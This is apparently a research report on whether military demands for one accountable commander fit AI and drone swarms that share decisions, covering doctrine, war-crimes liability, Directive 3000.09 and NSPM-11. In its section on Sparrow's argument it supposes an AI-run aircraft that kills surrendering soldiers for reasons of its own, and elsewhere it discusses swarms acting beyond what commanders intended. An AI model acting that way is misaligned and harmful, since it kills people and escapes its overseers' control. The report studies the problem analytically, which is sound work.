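# Single-authority military command and the design of AI with distributed decision-making

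## What do single-authority command and distributed decision-making mean?

Single-authority command means that one identifiable person, or one line of superiors, has the right to authorise, redirect and stop a system. Armed forces organise people this way and usually want their machines to fit the same pattern. Distributed decision-making means that several components each make part of a decision and none computes the whole. Engineers build it into drone swarms, whose machines coordinate with each other so that nobody has to steer them one by one, and into software in which many AI agents share a task.

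Single-authority command and distributed decision-making appear to conflict. A commander is supposed to be able to say who made a decision, and that is hard to tell when no component computes the whole of it. How far the two ideas conflict depends a good deal on what the components share among themselves. Armies faced a similar problem with people long before drones, and most of the vocabulary comes from their doctrine (the official guidance on how forces operate).

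### One commander and many subordinates

The UK Ministry of Defence's *UK Defence Doctrine* defines command as an authority that one individual holds to direct, coordinate and control military forces. Control is narrower. In the NATO wording given in the ministry's *Developing Command and Control* (2025), it is the authority a commander exercises over part of the activities of subordinate organisations, together with the responsibility for implementing orders. The Australian Defence Force's *ADF-P-0 Command* (2024) lists direction, feedback, information and communication as the means of achieving control, which therefore requires orders to go down and reports to come back up. A commander whose radio has failed still has command, because nobody else may give the orders, but has lost much of the control.

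Unity of command is the principle that all forces pursuing one purpose answer to one responsible commander. It is an established principle of US joint doctrine, the guidance that all the American services share. The foundational volume of that doctrine is Joint Publication 1, whose current first part, *Joint Warfighting*, is dated August 2023. The American definition of "command and control" also presupposes a single person at the top. The Joint Staff's *Mission Command* defines it as the exercise of authority and direction by "a properly designated commander" over the forces under him or her. Unity of effort is a weaker condition, which forces meet when they work toward a common objective, whether or not they share a commander.

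British doctrine differs slightly in emphasis. The UK's ten principles of war, in which "integration" recently replaced "cooperation", do not include unity of command. But the Centre for Army Leadership's *Mission Command and Leadership on Operations Since 1991* names it among the principles on which the British Army bases its whole philosophy of command.

A chain of command exists because one person can supervise only so many others. The overall commander therefore divides the force among subordinate commanders, each of whom receives authority (NDU Press, 2017). The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), a presidential directive on AI in national security, defines the chain as a "properly designated succession of individuals" through which authority, direction and control pass in pursuit of a lawful objective. The Defense Department's definition, as reproduced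 in the *Military Dictionary*, uses "commanding officers" instead of "individuals". Under both definitions, every link is a person. Many people in the chain hold authority, but it still counts as a single authority because when two of them disagree, a superior above them both can settle the matter.

Mission command is the practice of stating the aim and limits of a task and leaving subordinates to choose how to carry it out. *Mission Command in Networked Forces* (Kikuchi, 2024) traces it to the Prussian and German armies and describes how it works in American doctrine. The superior issues a mission order, which states the result but not the method, along with the commander's intent, a short statement of the operation's purpose and the end state it should reach. Commanders are supposed to write the intent themselves rather than leave it to their staff. Subordinates typically also need to know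 the intent of the commander two levels up, so that they can work out what that commander would want if the situation changes or communications fail. Their freedom is limited to what US Army doctrine calls "disciplined initiative", meaning initiative that stays within the intent.

Deciding how much to delegate is partly deciding who has to accept uncertainty. Kikuchi cites the military historian Martin van Creveld's point that senior commanders who centralize decisions reduce their own uncertainty but increase it for their subordinates, while those who delegate must accept more uncertainty at headquarters. The US Air Force long tried to combine the two approaches under the slogan "centralized control and decentralized execution", in which one commander has the responsibility and authority to plan, direct and coordinate an operation and others carry it out.

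A commander who uses mission command keeps full authority. The UK Ministry of Defence describes mission command as decentralised decision-making that remains responsive to superior direction, so the superior can take a decision back. In a 2013 remark that appears in a Joint Chiefs of Staff paper, a senior flag officer called it a myth that mission command means less control, and regarded an intent that everyone understands as a powerful method of control.

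Commanders remain responsible even when they delegate. For US naval commanding officers, the Code of Federal Regulations' *32 C.F.R. § 700.802 Responsibility* makes this responsibility "absolute" unless competent authority relieves them of it or the regulations provide otherwise. They may delegate authority for the execution of details, but this "shall in no way relieve the commanding officer of his or her continued responsibility". Small Wars Journal's *Commandership*, an essay on army command, goes further, holding commanders legally responsible for their subordinates' decisions as well as their own. That fairly describes a commander's accountability to superiors, but criminal liability is narrower and generally requires that the commander culpably failed to prevent or punish a crime.

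Suppose a captain orders a lieutenant to hold a bridge until dawn, and the lieutenant chooses where to put the machine guns. If the choice is bad and the bridge falls, the lieutenant answers to the captain for where the guns were placed, and the captain answers to the colonel for losing the bridge. Delegating the choice makes the lieutenant accountable too, but it doesn't reduce the captain's accountability.

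### Three things a system can distribute

Distributed decision-making has a much less settled place in doctrine. The nearest idea, which Kikuchi reports, is to extend mission command to "horizontal" coordination. Units would coordinate their actions with each other, using a shared understanding and the higher commander's intent, without waiting for a superior to do it. In engineering, the term also covers machines. In this usage, a component "decides" something when its output settles the matter, whether or not it has a mind.

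Engineers, commanders and lawyers can all say "distributed" and mean different things by it. Take ten drones looking for a mobile missile launcher.

The designers may distribute the computation by running it on several processors. For example, each drone analyses its own camera pictures and sends its findings to a ground station, where one planning program decides where every drone flies. Distributing the computation affects how much data the radios must carry and what happens when a processor fails, but it has almost no bearing on who is in charge, because a single program still makes all the decisions about where the drones go.

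They may also distribute the tactical choice of which machine does what. Then there is no planning program. Each drone compares its position and remaining fuel with its neighbours', and the drones exchange messages to settle which one searches which valley and which one follows the launcher once it turns up. No component holds the full plan, and the commander may not be able to predict where any given drone will be. The order is still to find the launcher in this area before dark.

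Authority, by contrast, concerns who may permit, redirect or stop an action, not who works out the answer. If the drones carry weapons and the officer who launched them may not fire without a second officer's consent, there are two authorities, even if one program on one machine makes every assignment. The same is true if five of the ten drones belong to another country whose own officer can recall them at any moment. A workable test is to ask what happens when two people with a say in the action disagree. The system has one authority if a superior can settle the disagreement immediately, and more than one if either person's refusal is final.

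The table below is organized by the number of components that make tactical choices and the number of independent authorities. A component may be a person, and the table does not cover computation.

| | One authority | Many authorities |
|---|---|---|
| **One deciding component** | A remotely piloted drone: one pilot steers it, under one chain of command | A centrally computed action that needs two people's consent |
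| **Many deciding components** | A swarm under one commander | A coalition network of separately commanded systems |

A system can move down the table without moving across it, and vice versa. Replacing a piloted drone with a swarm increases the number of components that make decisions, but the commander keeps the same authority. Requiring two people to consent to a launch divides the authority without changing what the computer does. Arguments about "decentralised" military AI go wrong when they confuse these two changes.

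In the coalition cell, "coalition" has a looser meaning than the UK Ministry of Defence gives it. The Ministry sets out six ways of working with partners, from "coexistence", in which organisations know of each other but do not interact, up to "coalition", in which partners hand a defined part of their authority to a single body. The cell describes what the Ministry calls "cooperation", the step just below coalition, in which organisations may share a process for making decisions without giving up any authority. Partners in a coalition in the Ministry's sense belong in the left-hand column, at least for the part of their authority they have handed over.

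The same British paper acknowledges that military command and control assumes "a commander", and that this does not meet every need of a force working with outside partners, over whom it may have little or no control. The paper still insists that every commander must understand, at all times, who holds which responsibilities and authorities and who is accountable for what. It gives legal and ethical reasons for this, and also a practical one, which is that ambiguity causes delay.

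Mission command belongs in the lower left of the table, next to the swarm, because both have many deciders under one authority. Armed forces have long experience of that combination, which is some reason to doubt that distributed choice and single command are incompatible in principle. But the comparison has limits. Under British doctrine, mission command depends on trust, which comes from shared experience, training and testing, and commanders should give more freedom to subordinates whose judgement has earned it. Engineers can test a drone, but nobody can court-martial it. When a captain delegates to a lieutenant, the lieutenant also becomes answerable, but delegating to a swarm adds decision-making components without adding anyone who answers for their choices.

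### The kill chain and the loop

The kill chain is the sequence of steps from noticing something to attacking it. The UK Ministry of Defence, following Christian Brose's book *The Kill Chain* (2020), counts three steps: understanding what is happening, deciding what to do, and taking action that creates an effect. A kill web is the newer variant, in which several alternative paths connect sensors, deciders and weapons, so that losing one node does not break the sequence. The "loop" terms describe a person's role in the sequence. With a human in the loop, the system stops before the action and cannot continue until a person approves. With a human on the loop, it continues by itself while a person watches and can interrupt. With a human out of the loop, nobody approves the action or can interrupt it once the system has started. People use these terms loosely, and one weapon may have a human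 in the loop for firing and out of the loop for navigation, so the label means little until someone specifies the step. The label also does not depend on the number of weapons, since a swarm of a hundred drones can have a human in the loop and a single missile can operate without one.

### Which kind of distribution does the demand restrict?

The main question in the rest of this report is which of these the military demand for one commander restricts: distributed computation, distributed tactical choice or distributed authority. The definitions settle part of this. If authority passes through one succession of individuals, a second, independent authority over the same system breaks the chain more or less by definition. The definitions don't cover where the calculations run.

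Tactical choice is the hard case. Under mission command, a commander can delegate it and keep authority, but the subordinate chooses only the means, within an intent that he or she understands. In the example of the ten drones, if the commander has picked out one launcher as the target and the drones settle among themselves which of them will strike it, they have chosen a means. But if the commander has approved strikes on "launchers in this area", the drones' messages may also settle whether a lorry under camouflage netting counts as a launcher. The tactical choice then determines who comes under attack, and the commander has permitted a strike on something he or she has never seen. The chain of command looks the same on paper in both cases, but it is much less clear whether the commander has exercised any real authority over the strike on the lorry.

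## Why do armed forces want one accountable commander?

Suppose the drones hunting for a missile launcher strike the lorry under the camouflage netting, and it turns out to have been carrying a farmer's irrigation pump. Everyone up the chain of command will want to know who decided. People wanted to know this long before drones, for four separate reasons. Forces that act on conflicting orders hurt themselves. Governments want the army to do what they decided and no more. Superiors have to supervise people who know things they don't. Courts need a person to try. Some of these reasons call for exactly one commander and others only for at least one, though people tend to group them all under "accountability".

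### Conflicting orders and friendly fire

Two commanders can each give orders that are sensible given the information they have and still get people killed, for example if one sends a company down a road while the other shells it. A common superior prevents this by dividing up space, time and targets between them before anyone moves, and by settling whatever the plan failed to cover.

Having one accountable commander doesn't require many detailed orders from that commander. *Achtung—Swarm!* (Bolen, 2025), a US Army major's proposal for large drone formations, begins with the Mongol invasion of Europe in 1240–41. Column commanders chose their own routes and tactics, as long as they kept to the operation's timetable and the overall strategy. Bolen's modern example is Azerbaijan's 2020 war with Armenia. Azerbaijani commanders marked out "reconnaissance strike zones", blocks of space where, according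 to Bolen, uncrewed aircraft could attack without further human approval. Whoever draws such a zone needs enough authority to keep friendly troops out of it.

A simple test of a force's coherence is whether incompatible orders to two of its parts get resolved before anyone fires. A force with a single commander can still fail this test. In April 1994, two US Air Force fighters shot down two US Army helicopters over northern Iraq, killing all 26 people aboard. All four aircraft belonged to the same task force, but the crews were on different radio frequencies. Two allied armies with separate commanders can pass the test if they agree on a boundary and stick to it. Coherence therefore mostly requires a rule about who gives way and someone who can decide when the rule doesn't cover a situation. Drones can apply the rule among themselves, leaving the commander to decide the cases nobody foresaw.

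### Political control

Governments decide to start wars and set limits on them, and the chain of command passes those limits down to the people who fire the weapons. Because everyone in the chain must obey the person above them, a government that wants to stop fighting doesn't have to negotiate with every battalion. *Bad, mad, and cooked* (2022), a chapter on civilian harm caused by teams of people and machines, links this political control to personal responsibility, warning that if people in war start to shed responsibility, "the connective tissue of war as a political act begins to fray".

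A test of political control should cover both whether the government's decision reaches the force and whether those who are supposed to oversee the force can find out what it did. A single chain of command is good at the first. On the second, Malik, Nayak and colleagues (2026), in *Democratic Accountability for Autonomous Systems*, offer some discouraging evidence from three cyber operations: Stuxnet, which they attribute to the United States and Israel, the Russian NotPetya attack, and the Volt Typhoon intrusions into American infrastructure, which the US government attributes to China. They found no legislative review of any of the three before deployment. They also concluded that, of the oversight bodies they examined in six democracies, at most one could lawfully receive a report on such an operation within 72 hours, the deadline they propose. The laws that let these bodies see secret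 material often keep particular ongoing operations from them.

Stuxnet and NotPetya show that a single chain of command gives control to the executive at the top, but may give none to parliament or the public. They provide little evidence about how machines make decisions, because they were self-spreading programs and not AI in the current sense.

### Supervising people who know more

A colonel may have to rely on a captain's report about a bridge that only the captain can see. Economists call this a principal–agent problem, in which the person giving orders depends on someone who has better information but may be mistaken, lazy or covering something up. Having one superior helps because that person knows it is their job to check. With two, each can assume the other has checked, and the subordinate can take awkward news to whichever is easier to please.

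Malik and colleagues use a distinction from the political scientists McCubbins and Schwartz that also applies to armies. Overseers can run "police patrols", looking for problems themselves, or rely on "fire alarms", waiting for someone to complain. Patrols take more resources. An army inspects its units, but it also relies heavily on soldiers who object or report what they saw, whereas a drone raises an alarm only if an engineer built it to do so.

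A superior needs to be able to catch a bad decision without being able to reproduce the reasoning behind it. A 2026 article on The Cove, the Australian Army's professional-development site, describes how hard this gets with AI. A targeting recommendation arrives from an ally's model with a confidence score of 0.94. Intelligence staff whom the commander has never met spent sixteen hours building the case. The commander has ninety seconds to authorise the strike, and the legal officer has thirty of those to advise. Writing as someone who has "been in the room", the author complains that published Australian doctrine sets no standard for that moment. The article suggests modest procedures, in which the operator would read out the recommendation, the score, the model's identity and the origin of its data, and the commander would acknowledge each. Riskier strikes would need a second person's approval.

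Annett and Giordano (2025), in *Autonomous Artificial Intelligence in Armed Conflict*, an essay from the US National Defense University, want more: live diagnostics, an immediate means of intervening, and a continuous record of what the system and its operators did. They argue that a commander who can't audit the system can only watch it. Neither piece reports a trial of its proposals, so it's hard to know how much they would help. But both pieces expose a weakness in the case for a single commander. Making one person accountable gives that person a reason to check the system but not the ability to do it, and Justice in Conflict's *Algorithms, Automation and Accountability* (2025) notes that commanders often lack the technical expertise.

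### What command responsibility requires

*Duty of Commanders*, in the Guide to Humanitarian Law, states that authority always comes with responsibility in the law of war. Commanders answer for their own criminal orders, like anyone else, but under the doctrine of command responsibility they may also answer for failing to act. The International Committee of the Red Cross note *Command Responsibility and Failure to Act* explains that armed forces normally operate under a command that is responsible for its subordinates' conduct, so punishing violations works only if superiors are held individually responsible for failing to stop them.

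The best-known version is article 28 of the Rome Statute, the treaty that created the International Criminal Court. A military commander is criminally responsible under it when all of the following hold:

- The commander had effective command and control, or effective authority and control, over certain forces.
- Those forces committed a crime within the court's jurisdiction.
- The crime resulted from the commander's failure to control them properly.
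- The commander knew, or "owing to the circumstances at the time, should have known", that they were committing the crime or about to.
- The commander did not take every necessary and reasonable step open to him or her to stop or punish the crime, or to refer it for investigation.

Civilian superiors get an easier standard of knowledge. They must have known, or have consciously disregarded information that clearly indicated the crimes.

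Legal accountability requires an investigator to find a person who had both the power and the knowledge to prevent an unlawful strike. Article 28 does not limit liability to one person, so a captain, a colonel and a general can all be liable for the same strike. The law therefore gives armies a reason to make someone responsible for every unit, but no reason to make only one person responsible.

### Three machines and a lorry

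A scout drone labels the lorry a missile launcher. An allocation program, which receives only the label and a position, assigns the target to the nearest armed drone. The armed drone fires and kills the driver. A lieutenant is operating the system, and a major has approved strikes on launchers in the area, but neither wanted to hit a farmer.

| Element of article 28 | If the machines are the "subordinates" | If the lieutenant is the subordinate |
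|---|---|---|
| Forces under the commander | Fails on the usual reading, which covers only people | Fits |
| Effective control | Fits in part: the major can redirect or withdraw them but not discipline them | Fits |
| An underlying crime | Fails: no machine forms criminal intent | Fails if the lieutenant honestly believed the label |
| Failure of control that led to the crime | Poor supervision may fit, but there is no crime for it to cause | The same |
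| Knowledge | Earlier errors may have warned the major of accidents, not of crimes | The same, unless the lieutenant was knowingly hitting civilians |
| Failure to take measures | Prevention fits; punishment and referral to prosecutors do not | Fits |

Whether command responsibility should cover autonomous weapons is disputed. Buchan and Tsagourias argue in *Autonomous Cyber Weapons and Command Responsibility* (2020) that it should. They think a commander's ability to direct an autonomous weapon, confine it to an area and withdraw it resembles control over soldiers. For the underlying crime, they think it is enough that the weapon carried out the physical part, such as attacking civilians, even though it had no guilty mind.

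Spadaro (2023), in *A Weapon is No Subordinate*, rejects both steps. Commanders direct and withdraw all their weapons, including howitzers, without those weapons being considered subordinates. She reviews the ten signs of effective control that trial judges listed in the case of Jean-Pierre Bemba, a Congolese militia leader whose conviction the appeals judges later overturned. These signs, which include the power to promote and discipline members of the force and whether the accused represents its ideology, make little sense for a drone. A machine also lacks a guilty mind. The law sometimes excuses a human subordinate and still holds the superior liable, but those cases are exceptions, whereas machines never have criminal intent.

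Spadaro's argument is stronger, at least under current law. Switching off a faulty drone prevents the next mistake, but it's a stretch to call that punishment. Her argument is also compatible with the view in *Meaningful human command* (2023) that every military unit, human or machine, must be under the command of a member of the armed forces. The major directs the drones and is accountable for directing them, but she isn't their superior in the sense that article 28 requires.

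Dividing the decision among three machines creates a further problem for Buchan and Tsagourias, because it is unclear which machine carried out the physical part of the crime. The scout attacked nobody, the allocation program had no picture of the lorry, and the armed drone didn't classify it. Gaeta's *Who Acts When Autonomous Weapons Strike?* examines whether anything an autonomous weapon does can count as a legal "act". One could treat all three machines as a single weapon that the major used, and then it would no longer matter legally which component did what. An investigator would still need matching records from all three to find out where the error began.

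Those records are also relevant to what the major knew. Suppose the scout had mislabelled four lorries the week before. Malik and colleagues warn against assuming that knowing a system's limits is enough. In the *Blaškić* case, the appeals judges of the Yugoslavia tribunal held that "had reason to know" does not mean "should have known", and that knowledge of "any kind of risk, however low" was not enough. Article 28 sets a deliberately broader standard for military commanders. But if the whole sequence takes a few seconds, the major may receive no warning before the harm occurs.

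A prosecutor could set aside the subordinates and charge the major directly. Under article 30 of the Rome Statute, a person intends a consequence if he or she is aware that it "will occur in the ordinary course of events". There is at least an argument that the major intended to hit civilians if he or she knew that half of the scout's "launchers" were civilian lorries, but hardly any if the proportion was one in ten thousand. An honest mistake of fact rules out criminal responsibility if it negates the required intent or knowledge, so the most likely result in the lorry case is that nobody is guilty of a war crime.

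If the lieutenant had looked through binoculars and mistaken the lorry for a launcher, there would probably be no war crime either. The legal scholar Kevin Jon Heller makes this comparison to argue that critics overstate the accountability gap. *Countering the Humans vs AWS Narrative and the Inevitable Accountability Gaps* (2025), a reply to him, stresses that accidents involving military AI fall outside the definitions of war crimes when no human had the relevant intent or knowledge. In this case, Heller seems right that most of the gap already existed. But using machines removes a milder form of accountability than a trial, because an army can question a careless human observer, retrain him or take him off the job, and other observers will notice.

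### Sparrow's argument for a responsibility gap

The philosopher Robert Sparrow made the moral version of this worry famous. Sparrow (2007), in *Killer Robots*, asks about something worse than a misread lorry. An aircraft run by a sophisticated AI deliberately bombs soldiers who have laid down their weapons, with full knowledge of the situation and for reasons of its own. Perhaps it calculated that guarding prisoners would cost too much. His argument runs roughly as follows:

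1. Fighting a war justly requires that someone can justly be held responsible for the deaths in it.
2. A sufficiently autonomous weapon chooses its own targets, for reasons that come from its internal states and its experience.
3. Its designers aren't responsible for choices they could neither predict nor control, provided they weren't negligent.
4. The commanding officer isn't responsible either, because orders influence the weapon's choices without determining them.
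5. The machine can't be responsible, because nobody can punish something that doesn't suffer.
6. So nobody can justly be held responsible, and using such weapons is wrong.

Sparrow bases premise 1 partly on respect for the enemy, which requires that somebody at least accept responsibility for killing them, and partly on consequences, since war crimes trials need defendants. He accepts that an occasional accident may leave nobody responsible, but he objects to weapons that typically do. For premise 3, he compares designers with parents, whom we don't blame for what their grown children do. Premise 5 leaves open the possibility of a machine with a full moral life, but sending such a machine to war would defeat the purpose of sparing soldiers.

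Most of the dispute is about premise 4. Sparrow accepts that an officer who fires long-range artillery is responsible for shells that land in the wrong place, and that the officer may also be responsible for a weapon that is merely unpredictable. He thinks a weapon that really chooses is different, and compares it to a child soldier, who has enough autonomy that adults don't control what he does but too little to bear the blame himself. One can still blame the officer, but that sometimes means punishing people for things they had no control over.

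By this standard, the strike on the lorry counts as a stray shell, because the scout had no reasons for killing a farmer. It mislabelled the lorry, and that risk came with the decision to use it. Sparrow's main argument therefore doesn't cover the three-machine case, though one of his side remarks does. He points out that a person with the final say may still depend on information from an AI, which leaves the question of who is responsible for that information. Requiring the lieutenant to approve each shot would not have helped much if the lieutenant could see only the word "launcher".

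### Who answers instead?

Schulzke (2013), in *Autonomous weapons and distributed responsibility*, replies that Sparrow is wrong to look at designers and commanders in isolation. Armies already distribute responsibility among decision makers at different levels, and the hierarchy limits the autonomy of those lower down. When a weapon works inside that hierarchy, its creators and its military and civilian superiors each bear a share of the responsibility. This fits the lorry case well, since someone accepted the scout's error rate, someone else decided that a bare label was enough for the allocation program, and the major approved a whole class of target. But several small shares may not add up to a crime by anybody, so Schulzke's answer works better for an inquiry or a promotion board than for a court.

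In 2019 the philosopher Himmelreich disputed premise 4, arguing that commanders can be responsible for what an autonomous weapon does because they control whether to deploy it. He restricts the claim to commanders who had a real choice, meaning that deploying the weapon risked harm and holding it back did not. He also sets aside the question of what the commander knew. Within those limits his reply looks sound: I can be responsible for letting a dangerous dog into a playground without controlling whom it bites. But in wartime holding back usually carries risks too, and in the lorry case it is unclear what the major knew.

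In *War Torts*, the legal scholar Rebecca Crootof (2016) finds that no one is directly liable if nobody intended the violation or acted recklessly, whether the system is treated as a weapon or as a soldier gone rogue. She would fill this gap in individual liability by making the state liable. A tort is a civil wrong for which the wrongdoer owes compensation, and a "war tort" would let the farmer's family claim without proving that any officer was a criminal. Malik and colleagues add that attributing the strike to the state is the easy part. Under the international rules on state responsibility, the conduct of a state's own organs counts as the state's conduct, regardless of which person or machine carried it out.

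A state can be held liable even if nobody can work out who in the chain of command made a decision, but blaming an individual requires knowing who made it. Someone who mainly wants victims compensated therefore has little reason to insist on a single commander over distributed decision-making. The case for a single commander is stronger for someone who wants officers to be afraid of making careless decisions.

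Newer work is split over how much AI has changed. *Responsibility in Machine-Age Warfare* (2026) argues that AI is one of many technologies, from artillery to precision missiles, that have moved people further from the harm they cause, and that it does not fundamentally change the moral structure of war. Malik and colleagues are more worried about the time between authorisation and attack, because a commander can later deny knowing what the system went on to do. These views can both be right, since the major still owes the farmer the same care but has to exercise much of it before launch, when she knows less about the particular lorry.

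### How general is the demand?

There is very broad agreement in principle. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) recounts that the states parties to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, including the United States and China, have affirmed that autonomous weapons must operate within a responsible chain of human command and control. The duties of commanders also bind non-state armed groups and people who command in practice without the title. The Rome Statute has a narrower reach because neither the United States nor China has joined it.

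China's military, the People's Liberation Army, accepts human command but normally divides it between a commander and a political commissar of equal standing. It is the armed force of the Communist Party, which exercises control within each unit through the commissar and a Party committee. The committee is supposed to take major decisions collectively, although in an emergency the commander and commissar may act first and report to it afterwards. At the very top, however, the "chairman responsibility system" gives final authority to one man, the chairman of the Central Military Commission.

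In American, British and Australian units, staff and lawyers advise and the commander decides. The wording these countries and NATO use for military AI keeps judgment or responsibility with people in the military chain of command, and none of it gives a political officer a share. The Chinese system also has a single authority, because a higher Party body can settle a dispute between commander and commissar, but it lacks one accountable commander at each level. The Party puts political control first and accepts some loss of speed and clarity. By principal–agent reasoning, adding a second supervisor such as the commissar is unwise unless the main fear is that the first is disloyal.

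Chinese military theorists writing about "intelligentised" warfare disagree over command in ways an American officer would recognise. Some expect combat at machine speed to outrun human decisions, while others want machines to calculate and advise and people to decide. The Party's role complicates this because a committee can't deliberate in ninety seconds. Fast AI would tend to move decisions toward the commander alone, or toward whoever set the software's limits beforehand. A leadership that distrusts its officers might welcome software that follows those limits exactly. It is hard to tell from outside where decisions would move. Malik and colleagues found no public record of the command chain for China's offensive cyber operations, and no Chinese institution with a mandate like that of the British or American intelligence committees.

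## What do current rules require of military AI?

No current American rule forbids a weapon that shares decision-making among its parts. The rules mainly concern who selects the targets, but they also require enough testing, auditing and ways to stop the weapon that some distributed designs are hard to get approved. The most important is the Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, issued in 2012 and reissued in January 2023. Michael Horowitz, who then ran the Pentagon's Emerging Capabilities Policy Office, told reporters that the new edition was "not a major policy change" and did not prohibit any particular weapon, according to Breaking Defense.

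In June 2026, NSPM-11, the presidential memorandum on AI in national security, gave the Pentagon 90 days to revise the directive. No revised text appears to have been public by early December 2026, so the clauses below come from the 2023 version.

### Who selects the target?

The directive counts a weapon system as autonomous if, after activation, it can pick targets and attack them "without further intervention by an operator". A semi-autonomous weapon system is intended to engage only the individual targets or "specific target groups" that an operator has selected. Some autonomous weapons are also "operator-supervised", meaning a person can step in and end an engagement before the damage becomes unacceptable. The 2012 definition, which the Federation of American Scientists quoted when it came out, used "human operator" instead of "operator". The change probably means little, because the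 current glossary defines an operator as a person.

A specific target group must be discrete, such as a particular formation of enemy tanks. A general class of targets, such as a model of tank, doesn't qualify. The distinction is fairly clear for the ten drones hunting a missile launcher. They work as a semi-autonomous weapon if the major has picked out one launcher, and as an autonomous weapon if she has approved strikes on "launchers in this area", because that is a class. A system built to work both ways counts as autonomous for the purpose of approval.

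The software in a semi-autonomous weapon may find, track and identify potential targets, rank the ones an operator has selected and decide when to fire, as long as the operator keeps control over the selection. The directive doesn't limit how many machines can share these decisions, so ten drones could negotiate routes, timing and which of them fires without counting as an autonomous weapon.

### Human judgment, time and area

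The directive's central clause requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The directive doesn't define "appropriate". In a July 2026 Just Security article, *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, Tan recalls that American diplomats told the United Nations in 2016 that the vagueness was deliberate, because the right level depends on where and how the weapon operates. The clause doesn't require anyone to control the weapon constantly. It also doesn't require all the judgment to come from one person, since it refers to "commanders and operators" in the plural.

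Testing, training and doctrine must also give "sufficient confidence" that the weapon will complete an engagement within the period and area that the commander and operator intended, and within any other relevant constraints. A weapon that can't do this must end the engagement or get further input from an operator before it continues. The directive lists degraded communications among the causes of failure that designers must guard against.

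Some of these limits are easy to build into a swarm. Each drone can carry its own map and clock and turn back at the boundary or the deadline without consulting the others. A limit on the group's total is harder. If the major allows three strikes in total and two have been used, two drones might each find a launcher at the same moment. Both can correctly work out that one strike remains, and both can fire. Preventing this requires the drones to agree on which one gets the last strike, or a single program to hand out permissions. The directive treats a deadline and a strike limit alike, though the strike limit takes far more engineering.

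Operators must also be able to understand the system. The interface has to show which actions the operator performs and which the machine does, report the system's status, and give clear procedures for switching functions on and off. Relevant staff must be able to audit and explain the technology and its data sources. Any AI in the weapon must follow the department's five 2020 ethical principles, under which AI should be responsible, equitable, traceable, reliable and governable. "Governable" includes the ability to disengage or deactivate a deployed system that shows unintended behaviour.

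Together, these clauses require some means of stopping a system, but only the definition of an operator-supervised weapon includes a person's ability to end an engagement already under way. The ethical principle doesn't specify who or what must deactivate the system, so a missile that cancels its own attack when it detects a problem might satisfy it.

The directive also requires designers to minimise "unintended engagements", in which force hits people or things that commanders or operators did not intend as targets, as in the strike on the farmer's lorry. The glossary defines minimising as reducing the probability and consequences of such engagements to acceptable levels while still meeting the mission's objectives, so one mistaken strike doesn't prove that anyone broke the rule.

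### Senior review and its exemptions

An autonomous weapon normally needs approval from three senior officials before formal development and again before fielding. Two of them are the same both times: the under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. The third is the under secretary for research and engineering before development, and the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment before fielding.

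The first review covers the design and the plans. Reviewers must verify, for example, that the targeting logic and the intended use account for risks to people and things that are not targets, and that lawyers have done a preliminary review. By the second review, trials must have shown that operators can exercise appropriate human judgment and that engineers can reprogram the system quickly enough to correct unintended behaviour.

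Four kinds of weapon skip the senior review and go through ordinary approval:

- Semi-autonomous weapons with no mode in which they are intended to work autonomously.
- Operator-supervised weapons that defend occupied bases, ships, vehicles or aircraft against sudden or overwhelming attack, and that select only materiel (equipment, as opposed to people) as targets.
- Operator-supervised weapons that protect deployed drones or other uncrewed vehicles, again only against materiel.
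- Autonomous weapons that use only non-lethal, non-kinetic force, such as jamming, against materiel.

The exemption for defending bases includes "networked defense", in which the weapon may be somewhere other than the base it protects, so its drafters evidently had some distributed systems in mind. A supervised group of interceptors that divides incoming drones among its members can skip the senior review, but a group that searches for launchers and chooses which ones to attack can't. The deputy secretary of defense can waive the review in cases of urgent military need.

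A modified weapon needs a new review if its algorithms, missions, operating environments, targets or expected enemy countermeasures differ substantially from what the officials approved. The list does not include the number of machines, so the managers of a programme approved for ten drones could argue that a thousand drones running the same software need no new approval. A large group may, however, behave quite differently from a small one. The testing rules partly cover this by requiring analysis of "unanticipated emergent behavior". Emergent behaviour arises from interactions between components and is not written into any one of them.

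Each of the three reviewers can block a weapon, but they all work under a single authority, the secretary of defense, who can settle a disagreement. Their approval covers whether to build and field the weapon. Once it is in service, the commander decides when to use it, within the limits the reviewers approved.

### NSPM-11 and the overdue revision

NSPM-11 applies to AI throughout the Pentagon, the intelligence agencies and other national security bodies, so it covers unarmed scouts and programs that assign targets as well as weapons. The White House requires this AI to be reliable, robust, steerable and controllable, and defines each term.

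The memorandum defines controllability as the ability to monitor how a system operates and what results it produces, and to take corrective action as needed. Under this definition, a swarm is controllable if an officer can see it drifting toward a village and call it back, even if she doesn't know why it drifted. Control engineers use the word for a stricter mathematical property, that suitable inputs can bring a system from any state to any other.

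Steerability is the ability to shape a system's "internal behavior" so that it pursues a given set of objectives. This definition is harder to apply to a swarm because the memorandum doesn't specify whether the "system" is one drone or all ten. If it is all ten, steering each drone isn't enough, because the drones might still act together in ways the engineers didn't expect.

The memorandum defines the chain of command as a succession of individuals, so an orchestrator can't be a link in it. An orchestrator is software that turns a commander's order into tasks for many machines or AI agents and tracks the results. It can pass the major's order along and divide up the work, but its authority to send a drone anywhere has to come from her. Commanders stay accountable at every level. The Council on Foreign Relations' *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right and Leaves Unresolved* points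 out that this puts accountability inside the military hierarchy instead of with an outside regulator. A separate clause stops commercial suppliers from keeping the power to disable AI that the forces depend on.

The order to revise Directive 3000.09 set a deadline of 3 September 2026 and required annual reviews after that. The aim was the "deliberate adoption of AI systems that respect the chain of command and operational authorities". Three months after the deadline, no revised text was public. The Pentagon may still have written one, since the White House also ordered a classified annex to the memorandum, but the public can't tell what any revision changed.

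Before the deadline, people disagreed about how much to expect. Jack Shanahan, a retired general and former head of the Pentagon's Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, told Breaking Defense that he didn't see NSPM-11 as "a dramatic break" and approved of its emphasis on testing, steerability and controllability. The 2023 directive has several testing rules for weapons that contain AI, but it doesn't cover the use and testing of AI outside weapon systems. NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate* overstated this gap by reporting that the directive doesn't cover the use and testing of AI. Four of ten officials in a congressional watchdog's survey reported project requirements that didn't align with the Pentagon's existing responsible-AI tenets, according to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026).

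### British and NATO rules

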